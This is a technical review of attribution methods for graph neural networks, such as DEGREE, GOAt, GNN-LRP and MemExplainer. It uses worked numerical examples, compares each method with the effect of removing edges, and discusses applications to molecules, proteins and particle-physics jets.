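The methods all rank node 1 as most important but differ on almost everything else. DEGREE conserves the output within each run, but its three scores come from three separate runs, so they need not add up to 5. Feng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because scores that don't add up can reveal interactions between nodes.

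### The order in which nodes enter

In a network of convolutions and ReLUs without biases, the target portion never depends on the background and passes through the same weights and ReLUs as an ordinary input. DEGREE's score for a group is therefore the output the network would produce if all other nodes had features of 0 and every edge stayed in place.

This weakens one of the main arguments for the method. Feng and colleagues present DEGREE as an alternative to perturbation methods, which may mislead because they feed the network unnatural inputs. But for the networks just described, DEGREE does the same calculation as a perturbation method. The two differ when the network has biases, because DEGREE assigns only part of each bias to the target, while a network with zeroed features would still use all of it.

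If the target contains every node except one, the background portion is the excluded node's occlusion score. For example, if the target is nodes 1 and 3, the target portion is 10 and the background portion is −5, so node 2's occlusion score is −5. Node 2 therefore gets 0 if it enters the network first and −5 if it enters last. LRP-0's score of −4 matches neither value because LRP-0 keeps each ReLU as it was in the actual prediction.

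Averaging over all possible orders avoids having to choose one. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In the example, the Shapley values of the three features are about 6.33, −2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 5. But the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of nodes, so calculating exact Shapley values this way usually takes too much computation.

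### How DEGREE searches for subgraphs

DEGREE's search for important subgraphs uses a partial version of this averaging. To score a group S, it samples sets of nearby nodes C by random walks and averages the difference

score(S and C together) − score(C alone)

In the example, if C contains only node 1, node 2 gets 4 − 8 = −4. If C contains nodes 1 and 3, node 2 gets 5 − 10 = −5. These negative contextual scores show that node 2 is evidence against the output, but its score of 0 as a lone target does not.

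The search starts from single nodes and grows them into groups. For each neighbour of a group, it calculates how much adding that neighbour would change the group's contextual score. It then measures how far this change is from the average over all the neighbours and adds every neighbour whose distance is at least 60% of the largest. Groups merge as they grow, forming a tree of nested groups, until they cover the graph or the search reaches its step limit. The tree can include nodes that count strongly against the prediction, since the search ignores whether a change is above or below the average.

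Feng and colleagues apply this to a molecule that a network correctly classified as mutagenic (likely to cause genetic mutations). An NO₂ group had a moderately positive score and a carbon ring had a negative one, but together they had a strongly positive score. Adding fixed node scores cannot produce this result. In a film review that another network misclassified, the search found a negative first half and a positive second half. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network did not capture the effect of the word "if" on the second half.

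The numerical comparison used four synthetic datasets and MUTAG, a set of molecules. The items counted as important were the nodes of a planted pattern in the synthetic graphs and the nitrogen–hydrogen and nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the molecules. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a random important item above a random unimportant one. PGExplainer, one of the baselines, trains a separate network to select edges.

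| Dataset | DEGREE | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | **0.991** | 0.963 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| BA-Community | **0.984** | 0.894 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.958 | **0.960** | 0.862 | 0.905 |
| Tree-Grid | **0.925** | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.612 |
| MUTAG | **0.875** | 0.836 | 0.742 | 0.787 |

These figures are for GCNs. DEGREE did about as well on networks with attention, except on Tree-Cycles, where its AUC fell to 0.919. But AUC measures only how well the explanation matches what the researchers considered important. The MUTAG network classified 77% of the test molecules correctly, so it may not have relied on the expected bonds.

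A smaller experiment avoids most of this uncertainty. Feng and colleagues gave a special feature to one random atom in half of the molecules and trained a network to detect whether a molecule contained such an atom. The network was always right, and DEGREE always identified the atom. The task is easy, but the network can hardly have used anything other than that atom to solve it.

### GOAt divides products equally

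Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, expand the output into a sum of products, much as GNN-LRP's theory does. In their small example, one entry of the output is

y = 10·A₁₁A₁₂A₂₃ + 8·A₁₁A₁₃A₃₃ + 11·A₁₂A₂₁A₁₃

where each A is an entry of the adjacency matrix and equals 1. Setting any one factor of the first product to 0 removes the whole 10, so GOAt gives each of the three factors 10/3. The entry A₁₁ appears in the first two products and gets 10/3 + 8/3 = 6. The scores of all six entries add up to 29, the value of y.

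Occlusion would give A₁₁ a score of 18, because removing it makes both products zero. GOAt's score is a third of occlusion's for all six entries, since every product has three different factors. In this example, equal sharing makes the scores add up to the output score and keeps occlusion's ranking.

A real network also has ReLUs, which are not products. GOAt rewrites each ReLU as multiplication by an activation pattern, the ratio of the neuron's output to its input, which is 1 when the ReLU passes its input and 0 when it blocks it. GOAt treats each activation pattern as a factor with its own share of the product, then divides that share equally among the inputs that can affect the neuron. Lu and colleagues describe this equal division as an approximation, because the nonlinearity makes the exact contributions hard to determine.

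In their experiments, they treat node features as constants and score only the edges. In the three-node example, this makes the walk 1→1→2 a product with three variables: the two steps and the activation pattern at the first-layer copy of node 1. Each variable gets a third of the walk's contribution of 4. The next table sums these shares over all walks and compares the totals with the effect of removing each step from both layers. Each edge appears twice, once for each direction.

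| Step | Direct share | Share from patterns | GOAt score | Drop in output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 2→1 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −2 |
| 1→2 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 5 |
| 2→2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3→2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2→3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3→3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 8 |

GOAt and removal both rank 1→2 as the most important step, but GOAt scores 2→2 well below 1→1, while removal ranks 2→2 above 1→1. The step 2→1 shows a problem with the second division. It carries −2 into node 1's first-layer neuron, which pushes the ReLU towards closing, yet it gets as much credit for the open ReLU as the step that carries in 4.

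This division matters even more in the larger networks that Lu and colleagues explain. In a GCN with three graph layers and a two-layer classifier, each product that contains a node feature also contains three adjacency entries and four activation patterns. If the feature is treated as a constant, four of the seven variables are activation patterns, so the approximate second division distributes more than half of each product's value.

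### GOAt's correction for biases

A bias can activate a ReLU without any input. GOAt would then credit the inputs with activity they did not cause, so it needs a correction.

Suppose a neuron receives 3 through an edge A and has a bias of 2. With activation pattern P, its output is 3AP + 2P = 5. The first product adds 1.5 to the edge's score and 1.5 to the pattern's, and the second adds 2 to the pattern's. The edge is the only input, so it also receives the pattern's 3.5, for a total of 5. But the neuron would output 2 without the edge. GOAt calculates the patterns' contributions without any input and subtracts them, which leaves the edge with 3. The corrected scores are meant to add up to the difference between the outputs with and without the input, instead of to the full output score.

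### Is equal sharing justified?

Equal sharing has good support when the factors of a product are independent. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) consider an image classifier that adds 2 to the score for "study room" if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present. The Shapley value gives each object a third of this interaction, while occlusion gives each object all of it. They show that fourteen attribution methods differ mainly in how they allocate such interactions and the separate effects of single inputs. They argue that a method should divide each interaction completely among the inputs involved. GOAt does this for a plain product, although the principle does not require equal shares.

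Equal shares also depend on the value that replaces an absent factor. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a way to compute Shapley values for products, allows this value to be 1 or a baseline. Take the product 2 × 3 = 6. If an absent factor equals 0, each factor gets a Shapley value of 3. If it equals 1, the factors get 2 and 3, which add up to the increase from 1 to 6. Zero is the natural choice for a missing edge, but less obviously so for a node feature, where 0 may be a meaningful value.

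Decompositions can also disagree about how to count a factor that appears more than once in a term. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the Shapley value divides a term such as x₁³x₂ equally between x₁ and x₂, however often each appears. GOAt first defines equal shares this way, but its final formula counts every appearance, so x₁ would get three quarters. In the running example, the walk 2→2→2 uses node 2's self-connection twice. Counting it once would raise the total direct share of the step 2→2 from 0.33 to 0.67.

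Lu and colleagues prove that the two ways of counting agree when the graph has many nodes. But in their proof, they count products as if every node could connect to every other. In a sparse graph, the number of walks that reach a node depends on how many neighbours the nodes around it have, so adding distant nodes does not make repeated steps rarer among those walks.

Their proof that the factors contribute equally has a similar weakness. It requires that switching one factor on or off not affect the others, and again relies on a large number of nodes to guarantee this. In the three-node example, the neuron at node 1 receives 4 from the step 1→1 and −2 from the step 2→1. Removing 1→1 closes the ReLU, so the step and the activation pattern are not independent. Adding a thousand nodes elsewhere in the graph would not change this, because the neuron receives input only from node 1 and its neighbours.

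Lu and colleagues reply that GOAt works well in experiments on graphs that aren't especially large. They tested it on six datasets and measured fidelity as the fall in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scoring edges. GOAt had higher fidelity than all the baselines at every number of removed edges they tried. But the baseline results came from an earlier paper, so they may be for networks that were trained differently.

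The GOAt paper also reports that its explanations are more consistent. On BA-2motif, three different explanations covered every graph that contains the house. This consistency is useful for summarising a model's behaviour, though a method could also be consistently wrong. GOAt averaged 0.05 to 0.83 seconds per example, depending on the dataset, and DEGREE averaged 0.37 to 1.02 seconds. These results suggest that GOAt finds influential edges quickly, but they do not test whether the factors are independent.

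### GOAt and edge gradients

He, Mishne and colleagues connect GOAt to GNN-GI, the gradient version of GNN-LRP. Each product in GOAt corresponds to a neuron-level walk and equals that walk's GNN-GI score. The first stage of GOAt divides each product by its number of factors, then sums the results over the walks that use each edge. He, Mishne and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for LRP can therefore compute this stage. Their proof leaves out the bias correction and the second division of the activation patterns.

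If a network has no biases and every appearance of a factor counts, all walks have the same number of factors, so dividing by that number in GOAt's first stage leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The direct shares in the table above are exactly the edge gradients divided by 3. In such a network, GOAt can rank edges differently from a simple gradient method only because of how it handles the activation patterns.

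### When does a decomposition match removal?

He, Mishne and colleagues prove that in a linear network, the gradient for an edge in a single layer equals its occlusion score in that layer. This holds because every walk uses exactly one edge in each layer, so the output depends linearly on the edge weights in any one layer. Removing several edges from one layer therefore changes the output by the sum of their scores.

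The result does not extend to an edge that appears in several layers. If the three-node network had no ReLUs, its output would be 4, and the gradient for edge 1–2 across both layers would also be 4. But removing that edge from both layers would lower the output by 6, to −2. The walk 2→1→2, which contributes −2, uses the edge twice, so its contribution enters the gradient twice but the effect of removal only once.

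ReLUs break the equivalence even within one layer. The following table compares the two scores for each first-layer step in the original example.

| First-layer step | Gradient score | Drop in output after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2→1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1→2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2→2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3→2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2→3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3→3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing 1→1 would lower node 1's sum from 2 to −2, but the ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the output falls by only 2. The same happens with 1→2. The gradient overstates both effects because it is calculated as if an open ReLU stays open.

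The step 2→3 shows the opposite error. The walk 2→3→2 scores 0 because node 3's first-layer sum is −1, so its ReLU outputs 0. Removing the step 2→3 from the first layer raises that sum to 1 and the model's output from 5 to 6. Neither the gradient nor LRP accounts for how node 2's message suppresses node 3. Removing edge 2–3 in both directions from the first layer would hide this effect, because node 2 would also lose the 1 it receives from node 3 and the output would stay at 5.

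He, Mishne and colleagues acknowledge that inactive neurons make it impossible to determine an edge's effect from gradients. They partly extend their theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each ReLU is open independently with the same probability. Averaged over these random patterns, the network behaves like a linear one, up to a constant factor. In the example, a probability of one half gives an average output of 2, while the actual output is 5. The assumption is therefore of little use for understanding an individual prediction, where the input determines which ReLUs are open.

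### What happens in trained networks

He, Mishne and colleagues then tested how much the nonlinearities matter in practice. They trained GCNs, graph attention networks and graph isomorphism networks with one to five layers on eight datasets, and compared gradient and occlusion scores in each layer. They report that the scores were generally similar, both in these networks and in a four-layer network that predicted the distance to an infected node.

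But their measure, cosine similarity, can be high despite errors like those in the example, because large scores dominate it. For the seven first-layer steps above, the similarity is 0.94, even though three of the scores are wrong and one of those three completely misses an effect.

Another of their experiments suggests that the problem can be much larger for whole edges. They gradually lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in all layers at once and checked whether its gradient changed sign. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. If the sign changes, the gradient at the original weight is a poor guide to the effect of removing the edge. The graph classification networks also used layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's features and may have contributed to the sign changes.

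*Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark by Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), shows that the choice of method matters in practice even for two-layer networks. It compares eight methods on the same predictions by GCNs and graph attention networks. One measure, pertinence, is how often changing the inputs in the order an explanation ranks them harms the prediction more than changing them in a random order. A random explanation should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties.

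| Task | Features, gradient times input | Features, LRP | Edges, gradient times input | Edges, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Node regression | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Edge classification | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Edge regression | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Gradient times input did better than LRP in every case. The gap is surprising for the GCNs, since LRP-0 and gradient times input should give identical feature scores in a ReLU network. It must come from a different LRP rule, from the attention networks or from the software's implementation of LRP. Two studies that report results for "LRP" may therefore be testing methods that give quite different explanations. The benchmark excludes DEGREE and GNN-LRP, partly because it requires methods to score both features and edges on all four tasks.

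## Which kinds of graph network can be decomposed?

The networks explained so far mostly add up features, apply weights and end in a ReLU. Many graph networks also contain attention, normalisation or memory, and each of these operations needs its own rule for passing relevance down.

### What a layer must allow

The basic requirement is that each output of a layer can be written as a sum of contributions from the inputs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, express this as a lemma about matrices. For a layer y = xW, they define

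P = diag(x) · W · diag(y)⁻¹

where diag(x) is a matrix with the numbers in x on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of P is the fraction of one output that comes from one input. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and their weights to the first output are 1, 4 and 7, that output is 1 + 8 + 21 = 30, and the fractions are 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70. Every column of P adds up to 1, so multiplying the relevances by P conserves their total. This is LRP-0 in matrix form, similar to the matrices of fractions that Xiong and colleagues use for GNN-LRP.

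The layers that are difficult to decompose multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. One can assign the product to either factor or split it between them, and each choice conserves the total. Attention, normalisation and memory updates all contain such products, so the rules for decomposing them depend partly on convention.

### Inner networks, skip connections and pooling

Schnake and colleagues treat the small neural network inside each layer of a graph isomorphism network (GIN) separately from the sum over neighbours. Ordinary LRP first passes relevance back through the small network to the sum, and GNN-LRP then divides it among the neighbours in proportion to their contributions to the sum. Suppose node 2 in the three-node example had such a network, and its sum of 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 had a relevance of 6. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 would then receive 8, −4 and 2. Adding layers to the small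 network does not lengthen the walks, because the relevance stays at the same node until it reaches the sum.

A skip connection adds a node's old features to its new ones. SchNet, the network for molecules, has one in every interaction block, and Schnake and colleagues treat it like a self-connection. The relevance of the sum must still be divided between the old feature and the update. If the old feature is 3 and the update is −2, LRP-0 divides a relevance of 1 into 3 and −2. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of LRP that works on single operations instead of whole layers. It divides the relevance of an addition in proportion to absolute values, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 in this example. The shares can no longer exceed the total, but the update now gets positive relevance even though it lowered the sum.

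For max pooling, DEGREE records which node supplied the largest value and keeps that node's target and background portions. But this rule ignores near-ties. If two nodes have values of 4 and 3.9, the first gets all the credit, although removing it would lower the result by only 0.1.

Other pooling methods merge nodes into clusters between layers. Schnake and colleagues say that GNN-LRP can handle these methods "in principle", because it allows different nodes and edges in each layer, but they do not test it on such a network.

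### Attention

A graph attention network (GAT) multiplies each neighbour's message by a coefficient, which it computes from the features of both nodes. A softmax makes a node's coefficients add up to 1.

The simplest approach is to hold the attention coefficients constant at their actual values. Feng and colleagues point out that a GCN can be viewed as an attention network whose coefficients depend only on the graph. The rules for GCNs therefore apply to a GAT with constant coefficients, but the decomposition leaves out the features' effect on the coefficients.

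Liu and colleagues instead use a rule from AttnLRP, a method developed for transformers. The rule assigns half of each product's relevance to the message and half to the coefficient. The coefficient's half passes unchanged through the softmax to the attention score. That score is a product of numbers from the two nodes, so the rule splits its relevance equally between those numbers.

For example, suppose a node has two neighbours with messages of 4 and 8 and coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. Its new feature is 3 + 2 = 5. The table compares the two rules with the effect of removing a neighbour, assuming the softmax then gives the other neighbour a coefficient of 1.

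| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | The node itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Half to the message, half to the coefficient | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Drop in the new feature after removal | −3 | 1 | – |

Both rules give neighbour 1 the larger share, even though removing it would raise the feature from 5 to 8. Neighbour 1 lowers the feature by reducing the attention given to neighbour 2, and neither rule accounts for this effect.

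DEGREE splits the coefficients between the target and the background. If γ and β are the target and background portions of an attention score, the target's share of the coefficient is

exp(|γ|) / (exp(|γ|) + exp(|β|))

With portions of 2 and 1, the target gets 73% of the coefficient. With portions of 0 and 1, it still gets 27%, although it contributed nothing to the score. Because the rule uses absolute values, a target that lowers the score gets as much of the coefficient as one that raises it by the same amount. The coefficient also multiplies a message that has two portions of its own, which produces mixed products, such as the target's part of the coefficient times the background's part of the message. Feng and colleagues do not specify how to assign these products.

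Despite these problems, DEGREE's AUC on GATs was at least 0.863 on all five datasets, while using the average attention coefficients as the explanation gave 0.667 to 0.824. However, Feng and colleagues did not test DEGREE with the coefficients held constant, so the results do not show whether splitting them helps. Splitting them can also take longer. On BA-Shapes, DEGREE took 1.98 seconds per explanation for the GAT and 0.44 seconds for the GCN.

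Graph transformers also use attention, often between all pairs of nodes. Rules for text transformers are a natural starting point, but implementations described as "LRP" may not apply it to the whole network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks. There appears to be no published test of LRP on graph transformers. Walk-based explanations would be harder to compute for them because a walk could move between any two nodes. With four such layers, a 25-node graph has 25⁵, or almost 10 million, walks.

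### Normalisation

Batch normalisation is fairly easy to handle after training. It then usually rescales and shifts each feature by fixed amounts, so one can merge it with the weights and biases of a neighbouring linear layer.

Layer normalisation is harder because it subtracts the mean of a node's features and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. For example, it turns the features 3 and 1 into 1 and −1, and does the same to 6 and 2. Since doubling the features leaves the result unchanged, gradient times input gives scores that add up to 0 instead of to the output. Holding the standard deviation constant fixes this. The first output is then 3 − (3 + 1)/2, which splits into 1.5 from the first feature and −0.5 from the second, for the correct total of 1. As with attention, the scores then leave out the features' effect on the part held constant, here the standard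 deviation.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP for forecasting models with a single backward pass, using modified derivatives at the attention and normalisation layers. There is less evidence for graph networks. Schnake and colleagues used a version of the image classifier VGG-16 without batch normalisation, so they did not test a rule for batch normalisation.

### Outputs that are not linear

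The last step of a network can also make decomposition difficult. To predict a molecule's dipole moment, SchNet computes a vector μ and outputs its length, which is not a linear function of μ. Schnake and colleagues therefore explain the dot product of μ with its own direction, holding the direction constant.

If μ is (3, 4), its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which equals the length. If one atom contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 4), their shares of the dot product are 1.8 and 3.2. For small changes to μ, the dot product changes at the same rate as the length, but larger changes can also alter the direction. Removing the first atom's contribution would shorten the vector from 5 to 4, a drop of 1 rather than the atom's share of 1.8.

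For a classifier, one can avoid the final softmax by explaining the difference between two class scores. Schnake and colleagues do this for sentiment, decomposing the positive score minus the negative one. A constant added to both scores then doesn't affect the explanation.

Equivariant networks for molecules present a related problem, because some of their features are vectors that rotate with the molecule, and their layers often multiply features together or use the lengths of vectors. Rules for ordinary features do not automatically cover these operations. Researchers have applied GNN-LRP to several molecular models, for example in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2024) and *Peering inside the black box* (2024), but rules that work for one architecture may not suit another.

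### Tracing relevance through memory

A temporal graph records a series of events, such as edits to Wikipedia pages or emails between employees. A temporal graph network (TGN) stores a memory vector for each node and updates it when the node takes part in an event. It makes a prediction by combining the memories of a node and its recent neighbours with the features of the events that connect them. Earlier explanation methods treat the final memories as fixed, so they miss the influence of the events that updated those memories.

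Liu and colleagues' method, MemExplainer, first divides the output among the current memories, the features of recent events and the time since each event. It then traces each memory back through its updates. At each update, it divides the memory's relevance among the event and the previous memories of the two nodes involved, then does the same for those memories.

The update is often a gated recurrent unit (GRU):

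new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × candidate

The network computes both the candidate and the gate g from the old memory and the event. MemExplainer gives the gate no relevance. In an example by Liu and colleagues, one number in the old memory is 0.1, the candidate is 0.075 and the gate is 0.537. The old memory's term is then about 0.046 and the candidate's is about 0.040, so the old memory directly gets 53% of the relevance and the candidate gets 47%, which the method divides further. Over the whole example, a relevance of 10 splits into 7.70 for the node's own old memory, 1.18 for its neighbour's and 1.12 for the event.

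The rule for the gate has the same drawback as holding attention coefficients constant. An event can erase a memory by pushing the gate towards 1 while the candidate is close to 0, but the rule gives the event little credit for this.

Liu and colleagues prove that each update conserves relevance, partly because they leave the biases out of the denominators. But their algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps, five in the main experiments, and doesn't assign any relevance still in the memories to an event. In the example, stopping after one update would leave 8.88 of the 10 unassigned. The event scores therefore add up to the output only if the tracing is complete and no relevance remains in the initial memories.

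In its last step, MemExplainer chooses a small set of events as the explanation. It searches for the set that minimises the estimated KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the original prediction and the prediction from the chosen events. Taking the events with the highest scores may not achieve this, because those scores may add up to far more than the original output. Suppose four events contribute 3, 2, −1.5 and −1, for a total of 2.5. The top two add up to 5, while 3 and −1 add up to 2, which gives a probability closer to the original. The estimate assumes that the network's output for the chosen events would equal the sum of their scores, but the network's nonlinearities may make the two differ.

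Liu and colleagues report that MemExplainer outperformed four other methods on nine datasets. The table shows the KL divergence between the original prediction and the prediction from 2% of the events, so lower is better. It covers seven of the datasets and omits two that are videos of human actions, with body joints as nodes. TempME, which searches for recurring patterns of events, was the best competing method on all seven.

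| Dataset | MemExplainer | Without memory tracing | With the highest-scoring events | TempME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (edits) | **0.059** | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| Reddit (posts) | **0.164** | 0.359 | 0.285 | 0.341 |
| UCI (student forum) | **0.060** | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| Enron (emails) | **0.073** | 0.177 | 0.146 | 0.138 |
| tgbn-trade (trade between countries) | **0.153** | 0.155 | 0.181 | 0.165 |
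| tgbn-genre (music) | **0.638** | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.705 |
| tgbn-reddit (posts) | **0.682** | 0.850 | 0.979 | 1.090 |

Memory tracing helped a lot on Enron but hardly at all on tgbn-trade. The method for choosing events was at least as important. MemExplainer chooses events to minimise an estimate of the same measure used in the test, and its advantage comes partly from this. With the highest-scoring events instead, the decomposition did worse than TempME on four of the seven datasets.

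Tracing further back did not always improve the explanations. As the depth increased from 2 to 10, the results on tgbn-trade and tgbn-genre improved and then got worse, while the results on Enron and UCI were better at lower depths. The number of branches can double with each step, but tracing to a depth of 10 still took at most six seconds. MemExplainer also beat the other methods on TGNs with attention. This is some evidence that the half-and-half rule works on graphs, although Liu and colleagues did not compare it with constant coefficients.

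### Tested rules and available software

The evidence for these rules varies between architectures:

| Architecture | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, GIN, spectral networks | GNN-LRP with the gamma rule | Tested by adding and removing nodes |
| SchNet | GNN-LRP with LRP-0 | Tested in the same way |
| GAT | DEGREE with split coefficients | Tested against expected nodes and edges |
| TGN | MemExplainer | Tested by keeping only the chosen events |
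| GraphSAGE with averaging, Neural FP | GNN-LRP | Schnake and colleagues list them as suitable but do not test them |
| Networks that merge nodes into clusters | GNN-LRP with different nodes in each layer | Proposal only |
| Graph transformers | Rules adapted from other transformers | No known test |

Using a tested rule can still require a lot of programming. The GNN-LRP code in DIG requires a network that can be separated into graph layers followed by ordinary layers. Its branch for GINs works only if the small network inside each layer has exactly two layers of weights. For other graph layers, the code looks for a single weight matrix to modify. Users can change the values of γ only by editing the code. DEGREE has a similar limitation because it replaces each type of layer with a version that tracks the two portions. Xiong and colleagues have also published code for their method, as have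 Liu and colleagues.

*Always Keep Your Promises* proposes working with single operations. This could reduce the need for model-specific code, because different architectures share many of the same operations. But the record that software keeps for automatic differentiation does not always contain the values a decomposition rule needs. For example, the derivative of a + b with respect to either number is 1, whatever their values, so the software does not need to store a and b. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to their sizes needs both numbers and must recover them from elsewhere.

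## What have the scores shown about trained models?

Most published studies that use these scores report that a network has learned something scientists already knew, and several report a flaw in the network. The most valuable result would be a new hypothesis that a later experiment confirmed. Any such finding needs evidence other than the scores, because a plausible pattern can also come from the data, the explanation method or the choice of example.

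### Agreement with known science

Schnake and colleagues trained their sentiment network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with their parse trees. They used GNN-LRP to explain its prediction for a sentence with mixed sentiment. The words "the best movies" counted towards a positive prediction and "boring pictures" counted against it. For comparison, they also explained a bag-of-words model, which scores each word separately. The word "like" counted as positive in the bag-of-words model even though it followed "didn't", but not in the GNN.

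They conclude that the GNN handles negation. Comparing it with a bag-of-words model is a useful check, because that model cannot represent negation and GNN-LRP gave a visibly different explanation for it. But the comparison covers only one sentence, and they do not report testing whether deleting "didn't" makes the GNN's prediction more positive.

Schnake and colleagues also studied SchNet, the network for molecules, which predicted the energies of 13,885 test molecules with an average error of 0.015 electronvolts. They defined energy so that a higher value means a molecule is harder to break apart. In paracetamol, the bonds in the aromatic ring and other bonds of higher order, meaning that the two atoms share more electron pairs, raised the predicted energy, while regions with single bonds lowered it. They then averaged the scores over 1,000 random molecules and found that a bond's contribution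 increased with its order.

This agrees with chemistry, even though SchNet doesn't receive bond orders as input. It does receive the distances between atoms, however, and higher-order bonds tend to be shorter, so the network may have learned a rule about length that correlates with bond order. Because the result is an average, it doesn't depend on a lucky choice of molecule, but its only outside support is the agreement with chemistry.

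They also explained SchNet's predictions of the dipole moment, after adjusting the output to make it linear. The contributions changed gradually from one end of paracetamol to the other, in line with its positive and negative poles, and the scores for 1,000 molecules were similarly aligned. Part of this pattern may come from the definition of a dipole moment, since a charge far from the centre contributes more than the same charge close to it.

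### Checking the forces in a simulated liquid

Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) made more independent checks in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*. They studied neural network potentials, which predict the energy of a group of molecules so that a computer can simulate how they move. To save computation, their networks represent each molecule of methane or water as a single bead. They trained two architectures, PaiNN and SO3Net, on data from detailed simulations of each liquid.

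They then grouped the walks by the beads they visit. All walks that visit the same two beads make up a two-body contribution, and all walks that visit the same three make up a three-body contribution. The output is an energy, so a negative contribution makes an arrangement more stable.

In both liquids, the two-body contributions showed strong repulsion between beads very close together. The three-body contributions were close to zero for methane but substantial for water. This makes physical sense because water molecules form hydrogen bonds in particular directions, so the angles between neighbours matter, while methane molecules attract each other weakly and about equally in all directions.

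Two checks support this reading. PaiNN and SO3Net gave similar results, although they process directions differently. Bonneau and colleagues also built a conventional model with only pairwise forces, which reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles in water wrong. This test does not use relevance scores, so it is good evidence that a model of water needs more than two-body terms. It does not show that the score for any particular group of three molecules is correct.

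The scores have no physical units. The networks use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so the relevances add up only approximately to the energy.

The same method gave a more detailed picture of NTL9, a small protein modelled with 39 amino acids and one bead for each. NTL9 can fold along two routes. The scores indicated that one pair of strands and the helix form first on one route, while a different pair of strands forms first on the other. Earlier simulations had found the same two routes.

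Bonneau and colleagues then changed two amino acids in the model, one at a time. The scores showed that nearby contacts became less stable, which agrees with earlier laboratory experiments that found both positions help stabilise the folded protein. This is a stronger test than looking at a single structure, because the scores had to change in the right direction. But the researchers already knew which positions mattered when they chose the mutations. They describe their work as validation on familiar systems and the search for new knowledge as the next step.

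### When two accurate models give different explanations

The scores for PaiNN and SO3Net agreed on water, but scores do not always agree across architectures. In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues compared SchNet with PaiNN on small molecules. They defined the interaction strength between two atoms as the share of total absolute relevance on walks that visit both.

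Interactions between bonded nitrogen atoms were the strongest type in SchNet's energy predictions and the weakest in PaiNN's. The researchers could not say which was closer to the truth. Both networks can be accurate while dividing the energy differently, so an accurate prediction does not guarantee that its decomposition describes the chemistry.

Other results matched their expectations better. They defined a model's interaction range as the longest distance between atoms on any walk whose absolute relevance was at least a thousandth of the top walk's. The range was shorter for a molecule's energy, which is roughly a sum over its parts, than for the energies of particular electron orbitals, which depend on the whole molecule. The range was also longer for the dipole moment in SchNet, but not in PaiNN. PaiNN stores directions as well as ordinary features, so it may be able to build up a dipole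 from local charges and smaller dipoles.

### Particle collisions

Mokhtar, Kansal and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction*, applied LRP to a network that identifies the particles produced in a collision from the tracks and energy deposits they leave in a detector. They trained the network on 50,000 simulated collisions. Computing scores for another 5,000 took about two days on one graphics processor. For each detected element, the scores cover its own features and those of its 16 nearest neighbours.

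Mokhtar and colleagues found that the electric charge feature was much more relevant when the network identified a charged hadron (a particle made of quarks) than when it identified a neutral one, which they acknowledge is unsurprising. The network also used more information from neighbours to identify charged hadrons. They suspect this is because a charged hadron can leave several tracks, but they did not test this explanation, for example by removing the neighbouring tracks.

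A later study, *Do graph neural networks learn traditional jet substructure?* (Mokhtar, Kansal and Duarte, 2022), included a better control. It examined ParticleNet, which classifies jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. A jet from a top quark typically contains three clusters of energetic particles, while a jet from a lighter quark or a gluon typically contains one. ParticleNet connects each particle to its nearest neighbours and rebuilds this graph in each of its three blocks, using the features computed so far.

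One study computed LRP edge scores for 10,000 jets and divided each jet into three clusters with a standard algorithm. By the network's last block, the most relevant edges joined different clusters more often in top-quark jets than in other jets. Ten networks with random weights showed almost no such difference, so it came from training rather than from the data or LRP alone.

Mokhtar and colleagues conclude that the network uses the number of clusters, but their result could also arise because training changes which particles the network joins. If the last graph contains more edges between clusters in top-quark jets, even a random selection of its edges would show a difference. Comparing the most relevant edges with random edges from the same trained network would separate the effect of the scores from that of the graph.

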